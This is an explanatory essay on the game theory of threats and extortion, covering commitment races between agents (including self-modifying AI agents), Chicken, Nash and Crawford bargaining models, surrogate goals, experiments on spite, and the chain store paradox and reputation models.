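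Kokotajlo stresses that "first" refers to which commitments an agent already knows about when it chooses, not to clock time. Agents learn about each other at different points in their own deliberations. Suppose that Alice committed in 2020 to threaten people like Bob, and that Bob committed in 2025 to refuse, without ever having heard of her. Alice committed five years earlier, but neither influenced the other. If in 2020 she had instead foreseen his 2025 commitment and given up her plan because of it, his commitment would have come first in the sense that matters.

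This gives agents a reason to commit before they have thought carefully. An agent who keeps thinking may make a wiser commitment, but she may also learn what others have committed to and then have to take it into account. According to Kokotajlo, such agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing early. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't commit herself to doing it.

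Commitments to resist bullies can be just as rash. In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the demander would get under the Nash bargaining solution, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

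The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are two rules for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. If two farmers are dividing 100 barrels of water and the first can use at most 50, the Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 33 and the second about 67, two-thirds of what each could have used. If each farmer has adopted the rule that favours him, they will demand about 117 barrels in total, and each will see the other's demand as bullying.

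A refuse-all policy can cause the same trouble, because people disagree about what counts as a threat. Suppose Alice sincerely believes Bob owes her $1,000, and has committed herself to punishing people who don't pay their debts. Bob sincerely believes he owes her nothing, and has committed himself never to pay under threat. Bob will lose everything he owns, even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

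Kokotajlo considers the objection that people seldom fight destructive wars over threats today. He replies that an artificial agent could bind itself by changing its own code, which people can't do. He adds that some such agents might be hard to retaliate against or have little reason to care about their reputation. He is not certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

### Holding firm without knowing the other side's choice

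An updateless agent can wait until a threat arrives, then do what a wiser version of her past self would have committed her to do. Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, accepts that this could prevent commitments that are simply careless, but argues that it doesn't help when both sides are updateless. Each will avoid taking the other's demand into account, because doing so would weaken its own bargaining position. In effect they choose without seeing each other's choices, and DiGiovanni concludes that they are back to playing Chicken.

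In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. Alice and Bob are in a similar position if each must decide whether to make a binding commitment before learning what the other has done. Suppose that when neither is committed, Bob can't tell whether Alice is bluffing and pays her $500 to go away. If only Alice is committed, she gets the full $1,000, and if only Bob is, she gives up.

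| | Bob stays flexible | Bob commits to refusing |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays flexible** | Alice +$500, Bob −$500 | 0 for both |
| **Alice commits to her threat** | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |

Let s be the probability that Alice has committed herself. If she hasn't, Bob saves $500 by being committed to refusing. If she has, his commitment costs him an extra $9,000. Committing is therefore better for him only if

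(1 − s) × $500 > s × $9,000

which means that s has to be below about 5.3 per cent. For Alice, committing gains an extra $500 if Bob is flexible and loses $500 if he is not. So she does better by committing as long as she thinks he is less than 50 per cent likely to have committed himself.

Alice can be much bolder than Bob because a clash harms her much less. If the button did $1,000,000 of damage to Bob instead of $10,000, he would have to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that she wasn't committed.

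Alice and Bob can each choose sensibly by their own estimates and still end up in the worst cell of the table. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Alice has committed herself. He expects to lose $200 on average if he commits to refusing and $510 if he stays flexible, so he commits. Alice thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Bob has committed himself. She expects to gain $550 by committing and $350 by staying flexible, so she commits too. DiGiovanni likewise says that war can be a mistake in hindsight without having been one given what was known beforehand. Intelligent agents needn't start with the same beliefs, so he sees no guarantee that they will avoid such clashes.

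Even if Alice and Bob shared the same beliefs, they could still clash. In the one equilibrium of this game where both sides choose at random, Alice commits herself one time in 19 and Bob commits himself half the time, so they clash about one time in 38.

Bob has even less reason to commit if he wouldn't have paid a flexible Alice anything, because he then gains nothing by committing when she is flexible and loses $9,000 when she isn't. A commitment that can't affect what Alice does helps him only if he would otherwise have paid someone who was bluffing. The break-even rule therefore depends on how many would-be threateners a target's policy deters.

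DiGiovanni nevertheless expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Extreme demands are riskier than fair ones, because fewer agents will accept them. But he argues against being confident that nobody will make extreme demands.

### Whether refusal has priority

Yudkowsky has argued that refusing a threat makes more sense than committing oneself to one. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a LessWrong question by the user CronoDAS, quotes him comparing rational agents with rocks. Nobody has any reason to threaten a rock, because it can't respond. Since it is easy to behave like a rock, Yudkowsky says, a rational agent should always do at least as well as one, unless it meets someone willing to accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. Being able to respond to offers is useful because it lets an agent make trades that benefit both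 sides, but being able to respond to threats only attracts them.

Yudkowsky's example adds a third option, Nuke, to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the ordinary game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Nuke leaves both players with −100 if either chooses it, so a player could defect and threaten to choose Nuke unless the other cooperates. Armstrong had considered a similar game in *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2010), where he called this tactic "nuclear blackmail". Yudkowsky points out that the tactic would be senseless against a rock that always defects. A player has a reason to use it only if he predicts that the other will respond by cooperating.

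Alice's and Bob's positions do seem to differ. Bob would keep his money if Alice didn't exist, so when he refuses her, he acts as if she had never made a demand. Alice would never spend $500 to press the button if Bob couldn't respond. If both see the situation without threats as the natural place to settle, they may avoid a clash. But Alice can still commit herself, and the difference won't help Bob if she has.

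CronoDAS replied by describing a threatener who attacks rocks too, so that his other victims won't see any advantage in acting like rocks. The threatener has in effect become a rock himself, because he makes the same threat whatever the other player is like. CronoDAS asked whether Yudkowsky would still refuse this threatener if refusing meant that both got nuked.

The threatener needn't care about making an example of anyone. In a later comment, CronoDAS imagined a threatener who expects nearly everyone he meets to give in and thinks this is worth the risk of an occasional nuclear war. Like the prosecutors in Armstrong's 2014 post, he does well as long as refusers are rare, and no refuser can influence him by being better at making decisions.

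DiGiovanni gives a more general reply to arguments of this kind. Someone who commits to a policy doesn't choose it as a best response to the other side's policy, because that would let them exploit her. She therefore can't be very confident that they will choose a best response to hers, though people who make such commitments often assume this. Alice can reason about refusals exactly as Yudkowsky reasons about threats. She can reason that backing down when refused would give people a reason to refuse her, while ignoring refusals would give anyone who knows she does so a reason to pay.

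The comparison with rocks therefore supports the same advice for both sides, and the outcome may depend more on what each would lose in a clash than on who is the threatener. The Baron stands to gain 10 and lose 100. If he has to commit himself without knowing what the Countess will do, he needs to be about 91 per cent sure that she will pay. Alice's threshold is still only one third, assuming she would get nothing if she stayed flexible. A target is safest from committed threateners when they have a great deal to lose, and Bob is less safe because Alice would lose little by ruining him.

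A target could try to treat rocks differently depending on their origin. She could swerve to avoid a boulder that rolled down a hill by accident, since refusing to move wouldn't discourage other boulders, but refuse to give way to a "rock" that somebody created to exploit her. A reader of Armstrong's post described a Countess who pays only blackmailers who would have blackmailed her anyway, and never anyone who became that way because she makes this exception.

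The 2025 LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* led to a discussion of whether this could work. A reader argued that refusing to give in to a rock punishes whoever decided to create it. If threateners often disguise themselves as rocks, people will come to suspect all rocks, and the disguise will stop working. The post's writer then noted that it seems harmless to give in to someone who turned himself into a rock before he could have known that anyone would, since this doesn't reward a plan to exploit the exception. But if enough people make this exception, turning oneself into a rock without finding out about those people becomes a winning strategy again, and the race to commit restarts.

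### What the bargaining models predict

Economists have built formal models of what happens when both sides of a negotiation can commit themselves. John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) describes a game in which each player first chooses a threat. After learning each other's threats, the players make their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, both players must carry out their threats.

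When both players value money equally, Nash's solution gives each of them what they would have had if the threats were carried out, plus half of what they save by agreeing. If Alice threatens to press the button, failing to agree would leave her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. If they agree, they have $20,000 between them, so agreeing saves $10,500 and each gets $5,250 of that. Alice finishes with $14,750, so Bob pays her $4,750. In general, he pays (H − k)/2.

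So in this game a threat helps Alice only if carrying it out would hurt Bob more than it hurts her. This doesn't contradict Slantchev's view that a threat can be credible without hurting the target more than the threatener. All threats are credible in Nash's game because the players can't back out of them, and the costs of carrying them out matter only because they affect how badly each side needs an agreement.

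Bob pays in this model partly because of the order of the moves. The players can commit to threats at the start, but Bob can't commit to a demand until the threats are fixed. A refuse-all policy commits Bob to demanding that he keep all his money, and it can influence Alice's threat only if he adopts it before she commits to that threat. Nash's solution therefore describes what happens to a target who can't commit in time.

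Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) models bargaining in which both sides can try to commit to their demands at the same time. Each side then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and decides whether to do so. Sometimes both would lose too much by backing down, so they fail to reach an agreement, even though each was right to attempt a commitment given what it knew at the time.

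In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen model two people dividing a sum of money, each of whom can try to commit to a demand at a small cost. If commitments always hold, three outcomes remain after the players rule out strategies that would not be justified against any sensible opponent: one player gets everything, the other does, or conflict is highly likely. If each attempt succeeds with probability q below 1, and the cost is small enough, the only remaining outcome is that both players try to commit to taking everything and end in conflict with probability q².

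Suppose two players are dividing $100, each attempt to commit succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and they split the money equally if neither is committed. If one player tries to commit to taking everything and the other waits, she gets $50 in the 20 per cent of cases where his attempt fails, an average of $10. If she also tries to commit to taking everything, she gets $100 in the 16 per cent of cases where only her attempt succeeds and $50 in the 4 per cent where both fail, an average of $18. She therefore does better by trying, but both attempts succeed 64 per cent of the time, and then neither player gets anything.

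The players can't settle on commitments to take half each, because either could get the same $50 by waiting and save the cost of committing. The other player would then do better by committing to take everything.

Bob still has $9,000 to lose if he refuses Alice's demand for $1,000, whereas a player who faces a demand for everything loses nothing by refusing. Greedy demands are therefore more likely than modest ones to end with both sides committed.

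If the two sides could read each other's source code, neither would have to commit itself in ignorance, which might seem to solve the problem. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) showed in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* how programs that read each other before choosing can cooperate without having identical code. They do this by proving facts about what the other will do, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. DiGiovanni notes that followers of causal decision theory could use such programs too.

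But he warns against expecting the same success with extortion. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer cooperating to both defecting, and they only need a way to make their cooperation conditional on the other's. Alice and Bob both want to avoid the button being pressed, but they disagree about how much Bob should pay, and reading each other's code doesn't resolve that disagreement.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) helps to explain why. It proves that when two players can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives both of them at least what they could secure for themselves against a hostile opponent. Alice can secure her own $10,000 by not pressing the button. Bob can secure nothing, because she could press it whatever he did. So there are equilibria where Bob pays nothing, $1,000, or nearly everything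 he has. Conditional commitments make all of these stable, but don't determine which one Alice and Bob should choose.

### Limiting the damage

If two sides can't be sure of avoiding incompatible commitments, they can try to make a clash less destructive. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes that each side commit to a share of the pie before looking at the other's commitment, and respond to an excessive claim by destroying only part of what the other side has. Suppose each claims 51 per cent. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49 per cent, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, so the clash destroys 6 per cent of the pie.

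The damage grows quickly as the claims get bigger. If both sides claimed *a* per cent under the same rule, each would keep 200 − 3*a* per cent. Claims of 60 per cent would leave each side with 20 per cent, and claims of two-thirds would leave them with nothing. The proposal therefore works best when the two sides nearly agree about what is fair, as Kokotajlo's two agents might. It would do little for Bob, who thinks that Alice's fair share of his money is zero.

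DiGiovanni discusses another of Yudkowsky's proposals, in which each side starts with the division it considers fair. Each side then offers a list of alternatives, each worse for itself and slightly worse for the other side, until the two lists meet. Neither side gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, and they avoid an all-out fight. But someone who expects the other side to back down has reason not to take part, because the procedure makes a clash less frightening and may encourage the other side to demand more. A refuser has a further reason to hesitate, because if Bob agrees to meet Alice partway, she still gains from her threat.

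Delay can also help. The post on commitment races argues that there is no great hurry, since an agent only has to commit before it examines the other side's commitments, and it can put off examining them while it thinks. The post's writer later became less sure that an agent could think clearly about bargaining without also imagining what others would do accurately enough to be influenced by it. Delay should at least prevent commitments that rest on a misunderstanding, such as a clash between two definitions of bullying. But if Alice and Bob understand the situation perfectly and still want different things, thinking longer won't remove their reasons to commit.

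DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements the closest thing to a general remedy, though he isn't certain they would work. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off, and it is safe if this holds however the two sides would otherwise have bargained. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea, and the Center on Long-Term Risk published a research agenda on it in April 2026. Surrogate goals are one example. Suppose Bob hires a lawyer to deal with threats and tells her to treat the loss of a worthless ornament exactly as she would have treated the loss of his $10,000. If Alice threatens the ornament instead, the lawyer pays whenever she would have paid before, so Alice collects as much as she would have. If both sides are committed and Alice carries out her threat, she smashes the ornament and Bob loses nothing he cares about. For this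 to work, smashing it must be no worse for Alice than pressing the button would have been, and she must believe that the lawyer won't refuse more often now that Bob has so little to lose.

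## Threateners who gain from the harm itself

A committed Alice still loses $500 when she ruins Bob, so she hopes she won't have to. Suppose instead that she has a grudge against him and his ruin is worth $800 to her. Pressing the button would then leave her $300 better off, so k in the three-step game is −$300.

Alice's average gain from threatening Bob was p·d − c − (1 − p)·x·k. When k is negative, the last term becomes a gain. She also doesn't need a timer, because she will press the button willingly, so x is 1. If g stands for her gain from the harm, which is −k, a threat pays when

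p·d + (1 − p)·g > c

If she is sure Bob will refuse, p is zero and the condition becomes g > c. Refusing therefore deters only threateners who gain less from the harm than they spend on the threat.

Let c be the cost of building the button. Alice pays it whether she wants Bob's money or only wants to ruin him. The table shows her overall gain with an expensive button and with a cheap one, assuming she leaves Bob alone if he pays.

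| | Button costs $400 | Button costs $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays $1,000 | +$600 | +$900 |
| Bob refuses and she ruins him | −$100 | +$200 |

If the button costs $400, Alice leaves Bob alone despite her grudge if she knows he will refuse. But he has to convince her more thoroughly than before that he won't pay, because she will now threaten him if she thinks there is more than a 14 per cent chance that he will. Without the grudge, she would need 60 per cent. If the button costs $100, she builds it and ruins him even if she is certain that he won't pay.

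The size of the harm also matters now, though it didn't when Alice only wanted money. If her pleasure grows in proportion to Bob's loss, pressing a button that costs her $500 and him $10,000 is worthwhile once she values each dollar he loses at more than five cents. If the button destroyed $1,000,000, a twentieth of a cent per dollar would be enough. Pleasure probably doesn't keep growing at the same rate as the damage, but even slight malice can make it worthwhile to carry out a threat that costs little and does enormous harm.

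### What paying buys

Whether Bob should pay depends partly on what Alice would do afterwards. The next table leaves out the cost of the button because Alice has already paid it.

| Alice's gain from ruining Bob | He pays, she leaves him alone | He pays, she presses anyway | He refuses, she leaves him alone | He refuses, she presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$500 (no grudge) | +$1,000 | +$500 | 0 | −$500 |
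| +$300 | +$1,000 | +$1,300 | 0 | +$300 |
| +$3,000 | +$1,000 | +$4,000 | 0 | +$3,000 |

A grudge against Bob makes Alice's threat more credible, but it also gives him reason to doubt her promise not to press the button if he pays, because she would still like to press it. A reputation for madness has the same effect on her threat and her promise.

If Alice would gain $300 by ruining Bob, she would still prefer his $1,000, so they can strike a bargain in which she hands over the button in exchange for the money. If he instead paid her $100 a month for ten months, she would have a reason to leave him alone until only $300 was still to come. After that, she would gain more by ruining him. Bob could avoid this problem by paying her indefinitely.

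Even without a guarantee, Bob may do better to pay once she has the button. If he refuses, he loses everything he owns, including the $1,000 she is asking for, so paying is worthwhile if there is any chance that the money will satisfy her. A threat to break his leg would be different, because he could pay the $1,000 and still have his leg broken.

An Alice who would gain $3,000 by ruining Bob won't give that up for $1,000. If she asks him for $1,000, she plans to take the money and ruin him too, so neither paying nor refusing protects him. They would both be better off if he paid her between $3,000 and $10,000 to give up the button. But this Alice would ruin Bob anyway if they made no deal, so her price for giving up the button is closer to an offer than to a threat, like the slave owner's proposal to skip a beating.

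People like her harm payers as well as refusers, so they are no reason to pay. One of the hundred people with buttons whom Bob might have met would have enjoyed ruining him. If that person would have ruined him even after he paid, being a known payer would cost Bob $1,090 on average instead of $1,000, while being a known refuser would still cost him $800.

Other threateners take no pleasure in the harm but gain from its effect on third parties. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions mafia members, who may win respect by carrying out threats, and school bullies, who may win status. Suppose Alice collects protection money on Bob's street, and ruining a shopkeeper who refuses brings in an extra $800 from his neighbours. Her net gain is again $300, so she may ruin Bob even if she knows he won't pay.

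This Alice will probably keep her word if Bob pays, because neighbours who saw her ruin someone who had paid would see no point in paying her themselves. Her gain from ruining Bob also depends on the neighbours. If they would all refuse whatever she did to him, ruining him would cost her $500 and bring in nothing. Refusal by everyone can therefore stop a racketeer even when one person's refusal can't, but it wouldn't stop someone acting out of a grudge.

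A group that wants publicity or recruits may be harder to satisfy. If it gains attention just by making a threat, c is negative, so the group benefits from the threat even if the target refuses and the group does nothing. Paying such a group is risky because the harm would make news whether or not the target had paid. The group has a reason to keep its word only if it also wants money from later targets.

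### Acquiring or faking a taste for harm

Suppose Bob refuses ordinary threats but makes deals with people who would enjoy ruining him, since his refusal doesn't deter them. To tell them apart, he considers what each person would do if she thought he could never pay. He refuses anyone who would leave him alone, but if she would ruin him anyway, he treats her demand as an offer and pays.

This gives Alice a reason to become someone who would enjoy ruining Bob. Without a grudge she gets nothing from him, but if she could make herself hate him, she would collect $1,000. If he pays and she gives up the button, she never has to spend the $500, so the change costs her nothing even by her original values. A grudge can therefore serve the same purpose as a timer. Schwarz suggests that vengefulness can protect a target from blackmail, but the same trait would make a threatener more dangerous.

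Pretending to want the harm is easier still. Alice could tell Bob how much she would love to see him penniless. If he believed her, he would pay, and if he didn't, she could give up and lose only what she had spent on the threat.

Bob could respond by also refusing anyone who made themselves enjoy causing harm in order to profit from it. If Alice foresees this, she has no reason to change her values. This reply is sound, but only under the same conditions as the original argument for refusing. Alice has to predict Bob's rule correctly before she changes. If she has already changed, she will ruin him when he refuses, because she now enjoys doing so.

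Bob would also have to find out where Alice's taste for harm came from. He could ask for proof that she harms people who have nothing to give her. Someone who was pretending would lose $500 each time she did this, while someone with a real taste for harm would gain. But if the proof let Alice collect $1,000 from each of a hundred people, she could pretend by harming almost two hundred strangers and still come out ahead. Asking for proof could therefore get many people hurt. It also wouldn't catch an Alice who had really changed, because her taste for harm would be real.

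Alice's history would be better evidence. If she was ruining people long before anyone paid her to stop, she probably didn't acquire a taste for it in order to profit. Alice could get around this by hiring Carl, who has enjoyed ruining people since childhood, and giving him the button. Carl has never changed his values, so Bob would have to ask why someone like Carl had the button. This is like having to work out whether a boulder rolled down a hill by accident or somebody pushed it.

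Cruel threateners may become common without any plan for Bob to discover. If cruel people collect more money from extortion than others do, they will tend to stay in it while gentler people leave. Bob would then meet many threateners who had always enjoyed doing harm, but he would meet so many of them because of the payments.

Refusing everyone avoids these questions, but it costs Bob $10,000 whenever he meets someone who enjoys causing harm but would have accepted payment and left him alone. The policy's cost therefore depends on how common such people are and how many more there would be if targets paid them.

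### Experiments on spite

Economists have studied spite by letting people destroy other people's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four. Everyone placed bets to build up some money, and the experimenters openly and arbitrarily gave two members of each group extra. Each person then had one chance to anonymously destroy some of the others' money by giving up some of their own.

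Destroying a pound cost 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence, depending on the session. Alice's button, at $500 for $10,000, matches the 5 pence price. In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of participants paid to destroy something, and the average participant lost 48.7 per cent of their earnings. The amount destroyed did not fall noticeably until the price reached 25 pence.

Much of this destruction probably came from envy or a sense of unfairness. Most participants destroyed at least as much of the richest person's money as of anyone else's, and those who received no gifts cared whether the others deserved what they had. Some participants may also have destroyed others' money to retaliate in advance against people they expected to destroy theirs.

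In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo dealt with this last possibility by carrying out the decisions of only one randomly chosen participant, so anyone whose decision counted was safe from everyone else's. Almost half the participants still paid to destroy money, eliminating about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove envy as a motive. Forty students in fixed pairs earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements, and both members of a pair could expect to earn the same. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's money without paying or gaining anything. They did so in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the victim could see who was responsible, and in 39.4 per cent when random losses helped to hide the culprit. Destruction also rose sharply in the final round, when the victim could no longer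 retaliate.

Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the hidden destruction to the pleasure of being nasty, though they accepted that some students may have been striking first at a partner they expected to be nasty. Experiments in which only one person can do harm rule out this fear. Jeon and Mago (2026) review four such experiments in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, in which zero, 4 per cent, 11 per cent and 15.5 per cent of people harmed the other. When the researchers in the two experiments with the lowest rates also let both sides strike, the rates rose to 77.8 per cent and about half, so fear can make people look far more malicious than they are.

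Boredom may explain some of the rest. Jeon and Mago report that people destroyed significantly less money when they had something else to do, and almost none when the experimenters described it as a group's common property.

In *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed someone else's money in about 30 per cent of the cases where they could. This average includes harm done out of envy, fear and revenge. The rates are much lower in experiments where only one person could destroy money, which are a better guide to pure spite.

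The experiment in *Extortion in the laboratory* (Bolle, Breitmoser and Schlächter, 2011) came closer to extortion. In each of 15 rounds, one player demanded money from another, who could comply or refuse, and the first player could punish a refusal. Backward induction predicts that if both players care only about money, the target will always refuse and the demander will never punish. But most targets complied, and demanders punished refusals more often and more severely as they gained experience.

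Bolle and colleagues say these results are compatible with demanders who value a target's losses in proportion to their size, as Alice does when she values each dollar Bob loses at five cents. The demanders may also have punished refusals in order to get more money in later rounds, which would make them more like racketeers than sadists.

Bob's break-even value of r, 10 per cent, lies within the range of rates for one-sided harm, but he can't use those rates to estimate r. Participants destroyed small sums, legally and anonymously, and sometimes at no cost to themselves. Few people who would destroy a stranger's 80 cents would spend $500 and risk prison to ruin him. On the other hand, people who choose to make threats may be crueller than the average participant, and a refusal may make them angrier.

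### Spite towards refusers

Alice might have nothing against Bob except that he refuses threats. Suppose she would lose $500 by ruining anyone else, but she enjoys humbling people who boast that they never give in, and would pay $800 to humble Bob. If the button costs $100 to build, she gains $200 by ruining him, even though she knows he won't pay. Bob's reputation for refusing threats deters ordinary threateners but attracts Alice, so he would do better to keep his policy quiet around her.

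Schwarz's imagined enemy of FDT agents is an extreme case, but people do sometimes pay to punish defiance. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Takahashi and Tanaka in Japan, where the government had asked businesses to close temporarily during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants gave up their own money to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open. When they learned that a shop was following safety rules or might go bankrupt, punishment fell back to its usual level.

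The participants were not extortionists, and they probably thought the government's request was legitimate. A threatener who sincerely believes that Bob owes her $1,000 may feel much the same about his refusal. The Japanese result suggests that she might be less hostile if he explained his reasons than if he defied her without explanation. An explanation is unlikely to work on someone who only wants an excuse to hurt him.

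### What can deter when refusal cannot

Bob can try to reduce what Alice gains from harming him. Suppose the button costs $100 to build and $500 to press, and Alice gets her $800 of satisfaction only if it works. If she knows that Bob won't pay, building it is worthwhile only if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of working, so a safeguard that blocks it slightly more than a quarter of the time would deter her. Such a safeguard would work less well against a group that gains publicity even from failed attacks.

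Defences also help against people who attack out of fear. In one experiment that Jeon and Mago review, researchers gave participants a way to protect themselves from the other player's strike. Most of those who had previously chosen to strike first now defended themselves instead.

Some defences against extortion don't work against threateners who act out of spite. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets could accumulate resources that a threatener can't use, such as knowledge instead of money. This makes the targets less attractive to someone who wants their resources, but not to someone who only wants them to suffer a loss.

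The prospect of retaliation can make Alice's decision depend again on whether Bob would refuse to pay. If he is certain to use his button that destroys $2,000 of her money, ruining him loses her $1,700 instead of gaining her $300. Even with a reliable timer, she would then need to be more than two-thirds sure that he would pay for the threat to be worth making. If she already knows that he won't pay, ruining him would gain her $200 overall without retaliation, so she should expect to lose money if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that he finds out who did it and destroys $2,000 of her money.

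Retaliating would cost Bob another $1,000, so Alice might doubt he would do it. Baumann thinks people may find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. He also suggests that potential targets could form coalitions to punish threateners, which would help someone who had lost the means to retaliate. Neither retaliation nor coalitions would deter a threatener who has nothing to lose or hopes to become a martyr.

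Being seen may discourage harm. Karakostas and colleagues estimate that people chose to destroy money about 15 percentage points less often when third parties could see them do it, though the estimate is imprecise. They found no such effect when only the victim could see. In Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment, by contrast, destruction was much rarer when the victim could see it, perhaps because the same two people kept meeting and the victim could retaliate.

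Denying publicity is a remedy for threateners who want an audience. If ruining Bob gained Alice $300 only because the whole city heard about it, keeping it out of the news would leave her with a loss, and refusal could deter her again. It would do less against a racketeer, because his audience is the people on Bob's street, who will hear about it anyway. It would do nothing if Alice only wanted to see Bob ruined. Silence also has a drawback for the target, because the public doesn't learn that he refused.

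## Reputation, tests of resolve and threats carried out against known refusers

If people hear that Bob refused Alice, they may decide not to threaten him. The usual argument for refusing terrorists is similarly that paying a ransom encourages more kidnappings, while refusing discourages them. Threateners don't have to understand how Bob reasons, because they can go by what he did last time. But the argument works only if there will be later occasions to threaten him, and only if threateners treat past refusals as evidence about future ones.

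Suppose Bob owns twenty warehouses, each in a different town and each holding $10,000 of goods, so he can be threatened more than once. One person in each town has a button like Alice's and a reliable timer. They decide in turn whether to demand $1,000, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns.

### The chain store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain store with branches in many towns. In one town after another, a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain can share the market or start a price war, which would cost both money. A price war in the first town looks worthwhile because it might frighten off all the later competitors.

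Backward induction gives a different answer. In the last of Bob's twenty towns there are no later threateners to deter, so he pays $1,000 rather than lose $10,000. The last threatener can predict this whatever Bob did in earlier towns. Refusing in the nineteenth town therefore wouldn't protect Bob in the twentieth, so he pays in the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so Bob has no reason to refuse even the first threat and pays $20,000 in all.

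In a 1974 working paper with the same title, Selten had already called the conflict between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing". He thought that explaining what people do would require a theory of limited rationality. Milgrom and Roberts (1981) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that the argument requires each competitor to be completely confident that the chain will not fight, even if it has fought every earlier one.

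The argument also depends on there being a last town that everyone knows about. Milgrom and Roberts show that if the series never ends, there can be an equilibrium in which the chain would fight any competitor and none enters. For Bob, refusing costs $9,000 more than paying and saves him $1,000 in each later encounter, so refusing is worthwhile only if he expects more than nine of them. The chance that the present threat is the last must therefore be below d/H, which is again 10 per cent. But an endless series doesn't make deterrence likely, because there is also an equilibrium in which Bob always pays and everybody threatens him, and there can be infinitely many others.

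### A small chance of meeting a true refuser

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the last town but assumes that competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars. In Bob's case, threateners would think there was a small chance that he was a true refuser, someone who refuses whatever the consequences. An ordinary Bob would rather pay if he faced only one threat.

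An ordinary Bob can preserve this small doubt by refusing. If he pays once, everyone knows that he is ordinary, and he will have to pay in all the remaining towns. Milgrom and Roberts reach the same result with a slightly different doubt, which is that the chain might follow a simple rule of always fighting.

Let b be the chance of refusal at which a threatener breaks even. If the threat costs nothing to make and the timer is reliable, b is d/(d + k). Let t be the chance, in the threateners' eyes, that Bob is a true refuser. Kreps and Wilson find that with n towns left, counting the present one, a threatener stays away if

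t > bⁿ

In the last town an ordinary Bob pays, so the threatener stays away only if t is above b. In the town before that, if t is below b, an ordinary Bob refuses just often enough for a refusal to raise t to b, which leaves the last threatener indifferent between threatening and staying away. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, the total chance of a refusal must then be t/b. The threatener in this earlier town stays away if t/b is above b, so t must be above b². Each extra town multiplies the threshold by b again.

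In one example, each threatener demands $6,000 and would lose $6,000 by carrying out the threat, so b is one half. The threateners initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that Bob is a true refuser.

| Towns left | Threatener stays away if t is above | At 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Threatens |
| 2 | 25% | Threatens |
| 3 | 12.5% | Threatens |
| 4 | 6.25% | Stays away |
| 10 | 0.1% | Stays away |

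The first seventeen threateners leave Bob alone, even if he is ordinary and they think he probably is, because an ordinary Bob would protect his reputation by refusing to give in.

With three towns left, the threatener makes her demand. An ordinary Bob refuses one time in three, which makes the total chance of a refusal 40 per cent. Refusing costs him $4,000 more than paying, but it raises t to 25 per cent. At that level the next threatener is indifferent between making a demand and staying away, and in equilibrium she stays away two times in three. This saves Bob $4,000 on average, which equals the extra cost of refusing.

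Reputation builds more slowly when threats are cheap to carry out. If each threatener lost only $500 by pressing the button, b would be about 92 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance that Bob was a true refuser would deter them only if 29 or more towns were left. With twenty towns, the first threatener would make her demand.

Kreps and Wilson are cautious about how much their model proves. They suspect that a theorist could get almost any behaviour out of a long game by choosing the right small doubt for the players to have, and game theory doesn't determine which doubts people will have.

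### When refusing costs much more than paying

The example used a demand of $6,000 because Kreps and Wilson's formula requires that preventing one threat save more than one refusal costs. Preventing a threat saves the demand, d, and refusing costs H − d more than paying, where H is the harm. So d must be greater than H − d, which means the harm must be less than twice the demand.

Bob's usual problem fails this test badly, because the harm is ten times the demand. A refusal costs him an extra $9,000, and each threat it prevents saves him $1,000. Kreps and Wilson say that threateners still stay away early in a long enough series, but the end of the game is more complicated and the simple threshold no longer holds.

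An ordinary Bob will pay in each of the last nine towns, because a refusal there could prevent at most eight later threats and save him $8,000, which is less than he would lose by refusing. If the harm were 1,000 times the demand, he would pay in the last 999. Concern for reputation therefore gives an ordinary target little reason to refuse catastrophic threats, since nobody expects to face a thousand of them.

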